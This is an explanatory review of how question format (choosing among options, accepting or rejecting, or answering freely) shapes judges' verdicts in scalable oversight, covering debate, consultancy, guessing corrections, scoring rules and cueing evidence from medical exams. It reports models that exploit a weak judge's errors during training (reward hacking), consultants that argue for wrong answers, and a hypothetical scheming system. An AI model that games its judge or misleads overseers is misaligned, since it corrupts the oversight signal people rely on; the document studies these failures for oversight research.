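# Selecting or Generating Answers: How Question Format Shapes Judgments in Scalable Oversight

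## What a judge can be asked: pick, accept or reject, or answer

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. The judge is the person or model whose verdict serves as the oversight signal. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which was mainly concerned with making the best use of scarce human attention, for instance by combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Supervision in that paper includes labels, reward signals and critiques. More human attention does not solve this problem if the people supervising cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

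Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arranged tasks by how much a person can still contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for the person to do, but the result is easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether an oddly built robot landed a backflip, even though hardly anyone could steer it through one. In a third group of tasks, the judge cannot evaluate even a finished and explained answer, because its flaw is too subtle to spot. For instance, only someone who plays Go roughly as well as the program AlphaZero can judge one of its moves.

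Experts now have the same difficulty with the benchmarks they write. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six physics benchmarks and found that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. In many cases, the model had solved the problem and the official solution was wrong.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier AI laboratory has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The evidence about judges therefore comes from experiments, and in each one the experimenters have to decide how to ask the judge the question.

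### What the verdict is for

In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model solve competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker model voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, so six favourable votes earned a reward of 0.75. Training pushed the stronger model towards whatever earned more reward, including answers that exploited the judge's mistakes. When the judge saw only the solution, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, likewise warn that if human annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their preferences yields a model that merely sounds truthful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger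 Models*, add that approving a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

A verdict can also decide whether someone uses an answer at all. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who cannot verify a model's whole argument but can carry out small checks on it, such as a conference organiser with a schedule that supposedly contains no clashes. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser tests one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. With fifty requirements and a single clash, one check misses the fault 98% of the time, so the organiser should want many passed checks before accepting. The paper calls a review certified if it accepts a false claim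 with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. More checks help meet the first target because they catch more false claims, but they make the second harder to meet because each check is another chance for the organiser to reject a sound schedule by mistake.

Finally, researchers collect verdicts to find out whether an oversight method works. Bowman and his colleagues do this by "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who mark the outcome at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

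For their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues did without the experts by using multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were already known. This convenience has shaped much of the literature. Multiple-choice datasets give the experimenter a reference answer, meaning one known to be correct, and wrong answers to compare with it. Nobody has reference answers for the tasks where oversight matters most. Kenton and colleagues (2026) remark that anyone who did would simply train on them and do without the judge. The most convenient format for testing an oversight method is therefore often unavailable when the method is put to use.

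### One question in three formats

Research on educational testing has long sorted questions by what the respondent must do. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, separates constructed-response questions, where students generate an answer, from selected-response questions, where they choose from a list. For judges of AI, it helps to treat accept/reject as a third format. The pharmacology question "Which class of blood-pressure drug often causes a dry cough?" can be asked in all three formats.

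The answer is angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors. *Angiotensin‐converting enzyme inhibitor induced cough compared with placebo, and other antihypertensives* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 135 randomised trials and found that the risk of cough with ACE inhibitors was 2.2 times that with placebo, 3.2 times that with angiotensin receptor blockers and 5.3 times that with calcium channel blockers.

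The free-response version tests generation, because the respondent sees one sentence and has to come up with the name. A blind guess will rarely succeed. The grader must also make a judgment, such as whether "lisinopril", a single drug in the class, counts as correct.

The same question becomes a selection task when it comes with a list of answers, such as ACE inhibitors, angiotensin receptor blockers, calcium channel blockers and thiazide diuretics. The list is the option set, and its three wrong answers are distractors. The respondent only has to rank the options, not recall an answer. With m options, blind guessing would reach an accuracy of 1/m, called the chance level, which is 25% here. According to the item-writing guide of the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021), a distractor can be partly right, as long as all the options lie on one scale and the right answer lies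 furthest along it. For example, some patients on angiotensin receptor blockers also cough, but less often than patients on ACE inhibitors.

Cutting the list to two options raises the chance level to 50%, but the difficulty then depends on which wrong answer is kept. Doctors frequently switch patients who develop a cough from an ACE inhibitor to an angiotensin receptor blocker. A respondent who remembers that one drug replaces the other, but not which replaces which, can only guess between those two. The same respondent could easily choose between ACE inhibitors and diuretics. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, while Michael and colleagues paired it with the wrong answer that earlier annotators had most often marked as the best distractor.

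The last version, "ACE inhibitors: correct or not?", is accept/reject. With no rival answers to rank, the judge has to set a cutoff. NBME has stopped using true-false items, in which the test-taker marks every option that is true, partly because deciding how true is true enough takes a judgment that may have nothing to do with medical knowledge. Its guide also warns against vague words such as "frequently", and the "often" in the drug question is just as vague. Hu and colleagues cite reported rates of cough between 3.9% and 35%. The meta-analysis *Adverse Effects of Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors in Humans* estimates roughly one additional case of cough for every 28 patients treated. A judge who knows all of this could decide that one in 28 is not "often" and reject the answer, even though the same judge would readily pick ACE inhibitors from the four options.

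A judge asked whether "calcium channel blockers" is the correct answer can also rightly say no without having any idea what the correct answer is.

Some questions can't be asked in all of these versions. NBME advises authors to cover the options and check whether the question still makes sense. The drug question still makes sense without its options, but "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?", one of the guide's flawed examples, is too vague to answer without them.

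### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues set up debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge names the winner. Asked where to go on holiday, for example, one says Alaska and the other Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only the line of argument the debaters chose to contest, rather than every consideration about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares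 the two.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the expert may be misleading and nobody else is there to object. In *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post, Fabien Roger proposed a variant in which the AI chooses which answer to defend and is trained to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even a scheming system does best by choosing the truth. That incentive disappears when the judge cannot tell true answers from false ones.

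### Three decisions about format

A researcher designing one of these protocols makes three separate choices: whether the AI selects or generates its answer, what the judge sees, and what the judge must return. Published descriptions tend not to distinguish them.

The term "open consultancy," for example, has been used both when the AI selects an answer and when it generates one. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2024), the consultant's answer was one of two options from a dataset. They ran consultancies for both options and counted a run as "open" when the assigned option matched the model's own choice. In the open consultancies of Elasky and colleagues, the AI writes a computer program or fills in a puzzle grid from scratch.

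What the judge sees matters just as much. In the consultancies that Michael and his colleagues ran, only one answer had an advocate, but the judge could read both options. A judge who distrusted the consultant could therefore switch to the other option, which had to be right if the consultant's was wrong. This made the task selection, although it resembled accept/reject. If the consultant's answer had been the only one shown, a distrustful judge could only have rejected it, without learning the correct one. The judge may also see less than the AI does. Some experiments withhold the source text the question depends on, and many hide the model's private reasoning.

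A judge can give more than a bare choice. Michael's judges gave a probability for each option and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally put on the correct answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. A judge who ends at 90% on the right answer after two extensions scores about −0.25, and one who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. The rule rewards honest probabilities, and the experimenter learns which answer the judge favored and how sure the judge was.

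Two verdicts can each be a single bit and still involve different work. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes oversight as binary classification without access to the ground truth. Its examples include deciding which of two responses is better and deciding whether a statement is true. Choosing the better response is selection, and the response chosen may still be bad.

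The table sets out how five protocols combine these decisions.

| Protocol | Where the AI's answer comes from | What the judge sees | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate game, Irving and colleagues | Each AI states its own | Question, both answers, the exchange | A winner |
| Assigned debate, Michael and colleagues | Experimenter assigns one of two options | Question, both options, arguments, short quotations | A probability for each option |
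| Open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues (2024) | AI selects one of two options | Question, both options, one side's arguments | One option |
| Proposer-critic debate, Elasky and colleagues | AI generates it | Problem, proposed answer, arguments from proposer and critic | Correct or incorrect |
| Training without a critic, Kenton and colleagues (2026) | AI generates it | Question and visible solution | Votes on whether the final answer is correct |

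Proposer-critic debate is the clearest example of a mixed format. Given the drug question, one AI writes "ACE inhibitors", a second agrees or objects, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. There is no set of options at any stage. In the original debate game, the AIs also generate their answers, but the judge then picks between them. Both answers may be wrong, and the rules allow both AIs to give the same one.

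Baselines also need to be compared with care, because the score expected from guessing depends on the question format. Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Elasky and colleagues both report "direct" question-answering, in which a model works alone. In the 2024 experiments the unaided judge picked between two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. Elasky's judges had to produce the entire solution. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning where every cell of a grid has to match. That score would be far below chance on a two-option test, but it shows a modest but real ability when the judge has to produce the whole grid.

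If the judge and the facts stay the same and only the format changes, how much does the accuracy of the verdict change? And if judges are more accurate in one format, does that format give better oversight? A judge may pick correctly from two options by luck, or because seeing the options brought the answer to mind. Neither is much help when a model has written a single answer and nobody knows whether it is right.

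## How much of a correct choice is guessing

The simplest way to take luck out of a multiple-choice score is to suppose that the respondent either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Let k be the share of questions whose answer the respondent knows, and m the number of options. The respondent gets all the known questions right and one in m of the others, so the expected accuracy is

p = k + (1 − k)/m.

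Solving for k gives the knowledge that lies behind an observed accuracy:

k = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

If a judge is right 76% of the time and guesses blindly when they don't know the answer, the share of answers they knew, k, depends on the number of options. With two options, k is 0.26/0.50, or 52%. With four it is 0.51/0.75, or 68%, and with ten it is 0.66/0.90, or 73%. In free response, a blind guess almost never succeeds, so k is about 76%.

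Differences between scores need the same correction. If an oversight method raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% on two-option questions, k doubles from 20% to 40%. On four-option questions, the same rise in accuracy would increase k from 47% to 60%. The model also allows Elasky's free-response baselines to be compared with two-option ones. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles unaided. A judge who knew that share of the answers would score 56% on a two-option test by guessing the rest.

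### The cost in precision

Subtracting the expected luck does not remove the noise that luck adds. If the judge answers n independent questions, the variance of the observed accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. Estimating k means dividing by (1 − 1/m), which stretches every error by the same factor, so

variance of the estimate of k = p(1 − p)/[n(1 − 1/m)²].

If the judge knows half the answers, p is 0.5 in free response and the variance is 0.25/n. With two options, p rises to 0.75 and the variance rises to 0.75/n, so the experimenter needs three times as many questions for the same precision. With four options, the experimenter needs about 1.7 times as many questions as in free response.

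| Format | Chance level | k implied by 76% accuracy | Questions needed for a standard error of 5 points, if k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 52% | 300 |
| Four options | 25% | 68% | about 167 |
| Ten options | 10% | 73% | about 122 |
| Free response | about 0 | about 76% | 100 |

The penalty is worse for weak judges. At k = 10%, a two-option test needs eleven times as many questions as free response, because nearly half of the judge's answers are lucky guesses. At k = 90%, it needs about twice as many. Two-option tests are therefore least efficient on the questions that matter for scalable oversight, those the judge mostly cannot answer.

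### How many options to offer

Many extra options do nothing in practice, so offering as many as possible helps examiners less than this arithmetic suggests. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 four-option questions from nursing tests in Hong Kong. They counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and it attracted weak students more than strong ones. Only 13.8% of the questions had three functioning distractors. The average question had 1.54, and one distractor in ten attracted nobody.

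A typical question on those tests thus had about two and a half plausible options. If guessers ignore the implausible ones, their chance of success is closer to 39% than 25%, and an accuracy of 76% implies a k of about 60% rather than 68%. This adjustment is rough because a few students may still choose a distractor that most dismiss.

Removing a distractor often changes results very little. Sunsundegui, Llorente-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, randomly picked half the questions in two medical exams in Navarra and asked each question's author to delete the least relevant distractor. That left 98 questions with three options and 100 with four. The median share of correct answers was 68% in both groups, and both separated strong students from weak ones equally well. Under the knowledge-or-guess model, going from four options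 to three should have raised 68% to about 72%. Few students had probably been choosing the deleted distractors, so removing them would have made little difference. Students could also leave questions blank, and they seem to have done so more often with three options, which would hide part of any rise.

Sunsundegui and colleagues compare their result with a 2005 meta-analysis by Michael Rodriguez, which favoured three options, and a 2025 network meta-analysis, which found three, four and five options comparable but rated its evidence as low-certainty. By contrast, *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* found advantages to a fifth option when it tested 150 listening questions with four and with five options. Accuracy fell from 57% to 54%, almost exactly the fall the model predicts from blind guessing alone. The five-option questions discriminated better between test-takers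 and took only about two seconds longer, so the developers kept the fifth option.

Going from two options to four cuts the number of questions needed to test an oversight method by almost half. Going from four to ten cuts the remaining number by only about a quarter. Added options reduce the number only if the judge could believe them.

### Correcting the score, and what the correction assumes

Examiners have long built the correction into the mark itself. The formula score is

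S = R − W/(m − 1),

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, and blanks count for nothing. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 ways of scoring such questions in 258 sources and traced this one to a 1924 article by Karl Holzinger. A blind guesser produces m − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so W wrong answers suggest that another W/(m − 1) answers were right by luck. A judge with 76 right and 24 wrong out of 100 scores 76 − 24 = 52 if there were two options and 76 − 8 = 68 if there were four. These are the values of k from before. When the respondent answers everything, the formula score is simply k multiplied by the number of questions.

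The formula assumes that people who do not know an answer know nothing about it, and that every wrong answer is an unlucky guess. Kanzow and colleagues report that critics have attacked both assumptions since the 1920s.

Partial knowledge makes k depend on the distractors. The respondent described earlier, who can't remember which of two blood-pressure drugs replaces the other, can rule out calcium channel blockers and diuretics when given all four options. This person is right half the time, which the formula converts to a k of one third. If the only options are ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, the respondent is still right half the time, but k is zero. If diuretics are the only distractor, the respondent is always right and k is 100%. The respondent's knowledge is the same in all three cases, so a two-option experiment with randomly chosen distractors, like the one by Kenton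 and colleagues (2024), cannot be compared directly with one that uses the most tempting distractor, like that of Michael and colleagues, even after the same correction for chance.

False beliefs, by contrast, lower the estimate. Suppose a respondent faces 100 four-option questions, knows 60 answers, confidently believes something false about 20 and guesses on the last 20. The expected result is 65 right and 35 wrong. This gives a formula score of about 53 rather than 60, because the formula deducts lucky guesses that the respondent never made. A judge whom an AI has persuaded to choose wrong answers can even score below chance. At 40% accuracy on two-option questions, k is −20%, which makes no sense as a share of known answers but is a useful warning that something is misleading the judge. The options themselves can also mislead the judge or remind the judge of the right answer, and the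 model allows for neither.

### Estimating the guessing rate from the data

An alternative is to estimate how often weak respondents succeed on each question, instead of assuming that the answer is 1/m. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind most large standardised tests, does this with the three-parameter model. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, give it as

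P(θ) = c + (1 − c) · 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the respondent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates people whose ability is just above b from those just below it. The guessing parameter c is the probability that someone of very low ability answers correctly. The equation has the same form as the knowledge-or-guess model, with c in place of 1/m and a curve that rises with ability in place of k. If c is 0.25 and the respondent's ability equals the question's difficulty, the curve equals one half and the probability of a right answer is 62.5%. The knowledge-or-guess model gives the same figure for four options and a k of 50%.

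Estimates of c are often below 1/m. According to *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, this is likely because weak respondents do not choose at random. They use what little they know, which leads them to wrong options more often than chance would. Good distractors are meant to have this effect.

*Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource 16* found that the three-parameter model fit its data best but used a simpler one, because estimating guessing parameters reliably takes much larger samples. An oversight experiment with one model as judge, or a few dozen people, is very unlikely to have enough data to estimate a separate guessing parameter (c) for every question.

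The standard model also gives everyone the same c on a given question, although some people guess more readily or more shrewdly than others. Sideridis and Alghamdi let the guessing rate vary from person to person. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 respondents and 6 to 40 questions, their version recovered the true values better than the three-parameter model did. But they built these differences into the simulated answers, so the result shows that the method can detect these differences where they exist. The simulations don't show how large the differences are among real test-takers.

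### Penalties work only by changing behaviour

If everyone answers every question, the formula score produces no fairer decisions than a simple count of right answers. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated five-option exams with the knowledge-or-guess model and marked them three ways, deducting nothing, a quarter of a point or a full point for each wrong answer. They set each pass mark at the score expected of someone with a k of 50%, which was 60%, 50% and 20% of the maximum, respectively. All three methods passed and failed exactly the same examinees, because each score is a stretched and shifted version of the others.

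The length of the exam and the examinee's distance from the cutoff mattered far more. An examinee with a k of 75% needed 10 questions for a 95% chance of the correct decision, one with a k of 55% needed 370, and one with a k of 51% needed 9,970. The simulation leaves out partial knowledge and differences in difficulty between questions, so these figures are not a guide to how long a real exam should be. But they show why an experiment with a hundred questions can distinguish a good judge from a very poor one yet fail to distinguish two similar protocols.

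Pink and colleagues also had every simulated examinee answer every question. Real examinees who face a penalty can leave questions blank, and some do so more readily than others.

A large study of this behaviour comes from the Netherlands, where medical students sit a "progress test" four times a year. It covers the knowledge expected at graduation, so first-year students cannot answer most of it. Until 2022 the test had 200 questions with two to four options each, a penalty for wrong answers, and a question mark option worth zero points. The schools then changed to a computer-adaptive test, which matches the difficulty of its questions to each student's earlier answers and has no question mark. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) linked the results of 5,914 students at seven schools who had taken both versions.

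In the knowledge-or-guess model, a blank and a blind guess earn the same on average. Two students with the same score on the old test should then do about equally well on the new one, however many questions each left blank. But the student who had left more blank tended to do better. Among first-year students with the same score on the old test, those who used the question mark one standard deviation more often scored, on average, 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new one. The figure fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth year. Evidently students had been leaving blank many questions on which they would have done better than chance.

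Risk aversion would explain this, since a cautious student gives up points that a bolder one with the same knowledge collects. But van Wijk and colleagues did not measure attitudes to risk and say that their data do not test this explanation directly. Lack of confidence would produce the same pattern. The result is also less uniform than the averages suggest. When the researchers sorted the fifth-year students into clusters with similar scores, the relationship within the clusters was mostly negative. One cluster of 236 students had used the question mark least and scored above average on the old test, then fell slightly below average on the new one. The researchers suspect that these students had learned to exploit the scoring rule, though they warn that the clusters are sensitive to the clustering method.

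An experiment with Dutch radiology residents supports the view that leaving questions blank lowers scores. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) had 337 residents take one half of a true-false test with a don't-know option and a penalty for wrong answers, and the other half with neither. After adjusting for training length and background, residents' scores on the half without penalties, used as a measure of their knowledge, explained 27% of the variation in their scores on the half with penalties (formula scores). How often they chose "don't know" explained another 8%. Among men, each additional percentage point of don't-know answers was associated with a formula score 0.39 points lower. Taken literally, this means the men would have answered about 70% of the skipped questions correctly. The true figure is probably lower, because half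 a test measures knowledge imprecisely and residents who know less also skip more.

Reliability, the consistency with which a test ranks people, was still higher with the don't-know option, averaging 0.74 against 0.62 without it. Ravesloot and colleagues describe a choice between bias and noise, because the option penalises caution and forced answers add luck. In *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017) found higher reliability with forced answers in a similar experiment with 298 medical students. Forced answering gave 0.80 and 0.82 on two tests, against 0.77 or less with the don't-know option. They used a different statistical model, left out first-year students, and had questions with more than two options. With more options, blind guesses succeed less often and add less noise, which may account for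 part of the disagreement. High reliability is also weak evidence that a test measures knowledge, because students who are consistently timid raise it too.

### Asking for a probability

A forced choice does not record how sure a judge is, so a judge who is 51% sure of an answer gives the same response as one who is 99% sure.

One remedy is to let people cross out the options they know to be wrong. Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025), in *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, gave science students 40 questions, half in this format and half in the usual format of picking one answer. On average, 70% of students earned at least some credit for a question by elimination, compared with 64.6% in the usual format. But the students rated the mental effort of elimination at 7.34 out of 9, compared with 4.80 for the usual format. A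 second group, which faced no penalty for crossing out the right answer, still rated the effort of elimination at 6.68.

Asking for a probability is a more complete remedy. Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 100 two-option questions, and each picks 76 correctly. Ann is certain about 52 of them and guesses on the other 48, getting half of them right. Ben is 76% sure every time. The knowledge-or-guess model gives both a k of 52%, but it describes only Ann. If they report probabilities, whoever uses their verdicts can accept the 52 that Ann is sure of and send the rest to someone else, but can't sort Ben's verdicts this way.

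The judge needs a reason to report honestly, but an obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, the judge earns the probability he or she placed on the right answer. A judge who is 60% sure and says so expects to earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but claiming certainty raises that to 0.60.

The logarithmic rule, which Michael and colleagues used with an added charge for time, pays log₂ of the probability placed on the right answer. If the judge believes an option with probability q and reports r, the expected score is

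q log₂ r + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r).

The expected score is highest where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which holds only when the judge's reported probability r equals their actual belief q. The quadratic rule gives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the option is right and r² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), where the first term comes from misstating the belief and the second from the judge's uncertainty. Only the first depends on the report, so the judge again does best by reporting r = q.

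Ann and Ben also score differently under these rules. Under the logarithmic rule, Ann scores 0 on each question she is certain of and −1 on each of the others, for an average of −0.48, while Ben averages −0.80. A judge who always said 50% would average −1, so by this measure Ann's verdicts carry about two and a half times as much information as Ben's.

The logarithmic and quadratic rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses 6.6 points, and one who puts 100% on it loses infinitely many. The quadratic penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic rule therefore suits settings where unwarranted certainty is dangerous, but one confident mistake can dominate the average in a small experiment.

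This requires more of the judge than choosing an option. The reports have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. The judge also has to care about the expected score rather than avoiding a bad result, so attitudes to risk can matter again. Some exams use certainty-based marking, in which students state how sure they are and lose more marks for confident mistakes. van Wijk and colleagues cite evidence that this separates ignorance from overconfidence better than formula scoring does, but also that risk-averse students understate their certainty when they are probably right. A scoring rule also doesn't protect a judge who has come to believe a falsehood. Working out the score requires knowing the right answer, so experimenters can train and test a judge's calibration only on questions with reference answers, and have to hope that it carries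 over to questions without them.

### When the judge may abstain

Abstaining is a crude way to report a probability. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L and an abstention scores 0, answering raises the expected score whenever q, the probability of being right, exceeds L/(1 + L). Under the formula score, L is 1/(m − 1), so the threshold is 1/m, the chance level. Answering with even a slight preference for one option therefore raises the expected score, and answering without one does not lower it. This classic penalty gives a judge who wants the highest expected score no reason to abstain, and people who abstain under it are often showing caution as much as ignorance.

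For abstention to mean "less than 90% sure", a wrong answer must lose nine times as many points as a right one earns. The harshest rule that Kanzow and colleagues list deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 75%.

In oversight, the threshold should depend on how much harm each error does. Suppose a judge can accept a proposed answer, reject it or send it to an expert, and the losses are 10 for accepting a wrong answer, 2 for rejecting a right one and 1 for using the expert. The judge should accept the answer if it is more than 90% likely to be right, reject it if it is less than 50% likely, and send it to the expert in between. The judge's estimate of that probability has to account for how often the proposer is right. A wide gap between the two thresholds makes sense if, as Elasky and colleagues argue, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right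 one.

Abstentions also make results harder to interpret. Suppose a judge decides 60 of 100 two-option questions, gets 54 right and abstains on the other 40. Its accuracy on decided questions is 90%, which looks far better than the 76% of a judge who always answers. If the first judge knew nothing about the other 40, forcing it to choose would bring its total to 74 on average. If it would have got 65% of them right, its total would be 80. The 90% is the same in both cases, so a fair comparison needs to include the number of abstentions and an estimate of how many of those questions the judge would have got right.

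*The progress test of medicine* describes how Dutch examiners asked students who abstained by choosing the question mark to also indicate the option they thought most likely. Counting these answers raised the share of correct ones, which suggested that forced answers bring out partial knowledge. A judge of AI answers could likewise abstain from the decision but still give the experimenter a best guess. A probability would be better still, because the experimenter could apply any threshold afterwards and see how many wrong answers each one lets through.

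## How answer options help and mislead people

Answer options carry information that can change a respondent's answer, which the guessing model leaves out by treating the choice as random. A respondent who could not name the class of drug behind a dry cough may read "ACE inhibitors" and remember at once. Examiners call it positive cueing when the options lead someone to a right answer they would not have given unaided. Negative cueing leads someone to a wrong answer they would not have given unaided, as when a respondent who would have written "ACE inhibitors" sees "angiotensin receptor blockers" on the list, recalls that these drugs are mentioned whenever a patient coughs, and picks them instead.

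Lucky guessers also get questions right that they would otherwise have missed, but the content of the options does not help them. Blind guessers would do just as well if the options were in a language they could not read. Many real answers combine cueing and luck. A respondent who can rule out two of the four drug classes has used the options to improve the odds, but still has to guess between the other two.

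To detect cueing, researchers put the same question to the same person in both formats and sort the pairs of answers.

| | Right with options | Wrong with options |
|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | Knows the answer | Negative cueing |
| Wrong unaided | Positive cueing or a lucky guess | Does not know, even with options |

The gap between a person's two scores is positive cueing minus negative cueing. A gain of 15 points can therefore mean that the options helped on 15% of the questions and misled on none, or that they helped on 25% and misled on 10%.

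### Who gets cued

*A closer look at cueing effects in multiple-choice questions* (Schuwirth, van der Vleuten and Donkers, 1996) compared short-answer and multiple-choice questions with matched content. The multiple-choice versions were easier by a modest but stable margin, though the options sometimes led people to wrong answers (negative cueing).

How often answer options help or mislead people depends partly on how many would have answered correctly without them. Positive cueing, in which the options lead someone to a right answer they would have missed, has more room to occur on hard questions and among novices. There is more room for negative cueing on easy questions and among experts, since it can only affect people who would have been right. Experts may still lose few of their right answers if they are surer of what they know.

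In scalable oversight, judges face questions they find hard. By this reasoning, answer options will mostly help these judges, and will help them more than they would help experts, so an experiment that offers options will overstate how well the judges could do without them.

In many studies of cueing, everyone answers the open questions first and then the same questions with options. Some of the apparent cueing may therefore come from thinking about the question a second time.

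### The same exam with and without options

van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, dealt with this problem by randomising the order. They gave practice exams to 375 medical students in Leiden, 216 on a first-year course and 159 on a second-year course. Each student answered about 25 questions twice, once by writing one to four words and once by choosing from options. Half the students were to start with the short answers and half with the options, and nobody could return to the first part after starting the second.

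| | First-year course | Second-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, taken first | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| Options, taken first | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| Short answers, taken after the options | 72.3% | 58.4% |
| Options, taken after the short answers | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Reliability of short answers, taken first | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Reliability of options, taken first | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Positive cueing in the median student, short answers first | 20.0% | 20.8% |
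| Positive cueing in the median student, options first | 4.0% | 8.3% |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison, because neither group had seen the questions before. Students scored 14 points higher with options in the first-year course and 18 points higher in the second-year course. The experiment closely followed a British one that Sam and colleagues reported in *Very-short-answer questions* (2018), where scores averaged 52.4% for short answers and 69.7% with options.

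The students who saw the options first did much better on the short answers. In the first-year course they scored 72.3%, against 57.0% for students who had not yet seen any options, and the advantage of the multiple-choice format disappeared. They could remember the list even though they could not look back at it. This also explains why measured positive cueing was so much lower in the options-first groups, because a student who has picked the right answer from a list will often write it down a few minutes later, and the two correct answers then look like knowledge. Once people have seen the options, their later answers no longer show what they would have said unaided, and they can remember wrong options as well as right ones.

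Negative cueing was rarer. The median student who took the short answers first showed it on about 4% of the questions in either course.

Exclusions weakened the randomisation. Van Wijk and colleagues (2023) left out students who had used study materials or had not consented, and fewer than two thirds of those who sat each exam remained in the analysis. In the second-year course, this left 90 students in one group and 69 in the other. The exams also had no stakes, so some students may not have tried very hard to recall an answer.

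### How much of the gain is luck

The second-year course used 24 questions with four options each, so a blind guess had a one-in-four chance of being right. Students who started with short answers got 51.6% right. If they had then guessed blindly on the 48.4% they missed, their scores would have risen by about 12 percentage points, or three questions for a typical student. The observed rate of positive cueing, in which the options turned a wrong answer into a right one, was higher, at about 21%, or five questions.

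The 21% is a median, whereas the 12 points come from an average. The mismatch probably does little harm. The group's average score rose by 20.9 points between the two parts, and since negative cueing had already taken something away, average positive cueing must have been at least about that high. (The second score covers 64 of the 69 students.)

Blind guessing therefore explains all but about nine points of the gain. Students may not have recognised the right answer on 9% of the questions, however, because ruling out some options also improves a guess. If they had narrowed every missed question down to two options and picked one at random, luck would have added 24 points, more than the whole gain. They also had the advantage of reading each question for the second time. Comparing the two groups removes this advantage and still leaves a gap. Correcting the 70.0% for guessing gives 60%, about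 eight points above the short-answer score.

The 12-point estimate could also be too high, because students with false beliefs pick distractors without guessing. Van Wijk and colleagues (2023) themselves consider it nearly impossible to separate guessing from cueing in multiple-choice questions.

A high-stakes medical exam provides better evidence on guessing. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) added four trial questions to each copy of an NBME internal medicine exam, two with answer options and two without. No examinee saw the same question in both formats, so reconsidering a question in the second format could not affect the result. On the 71 questions the researchers could score, examinees averaged 80% with options and 65% without.

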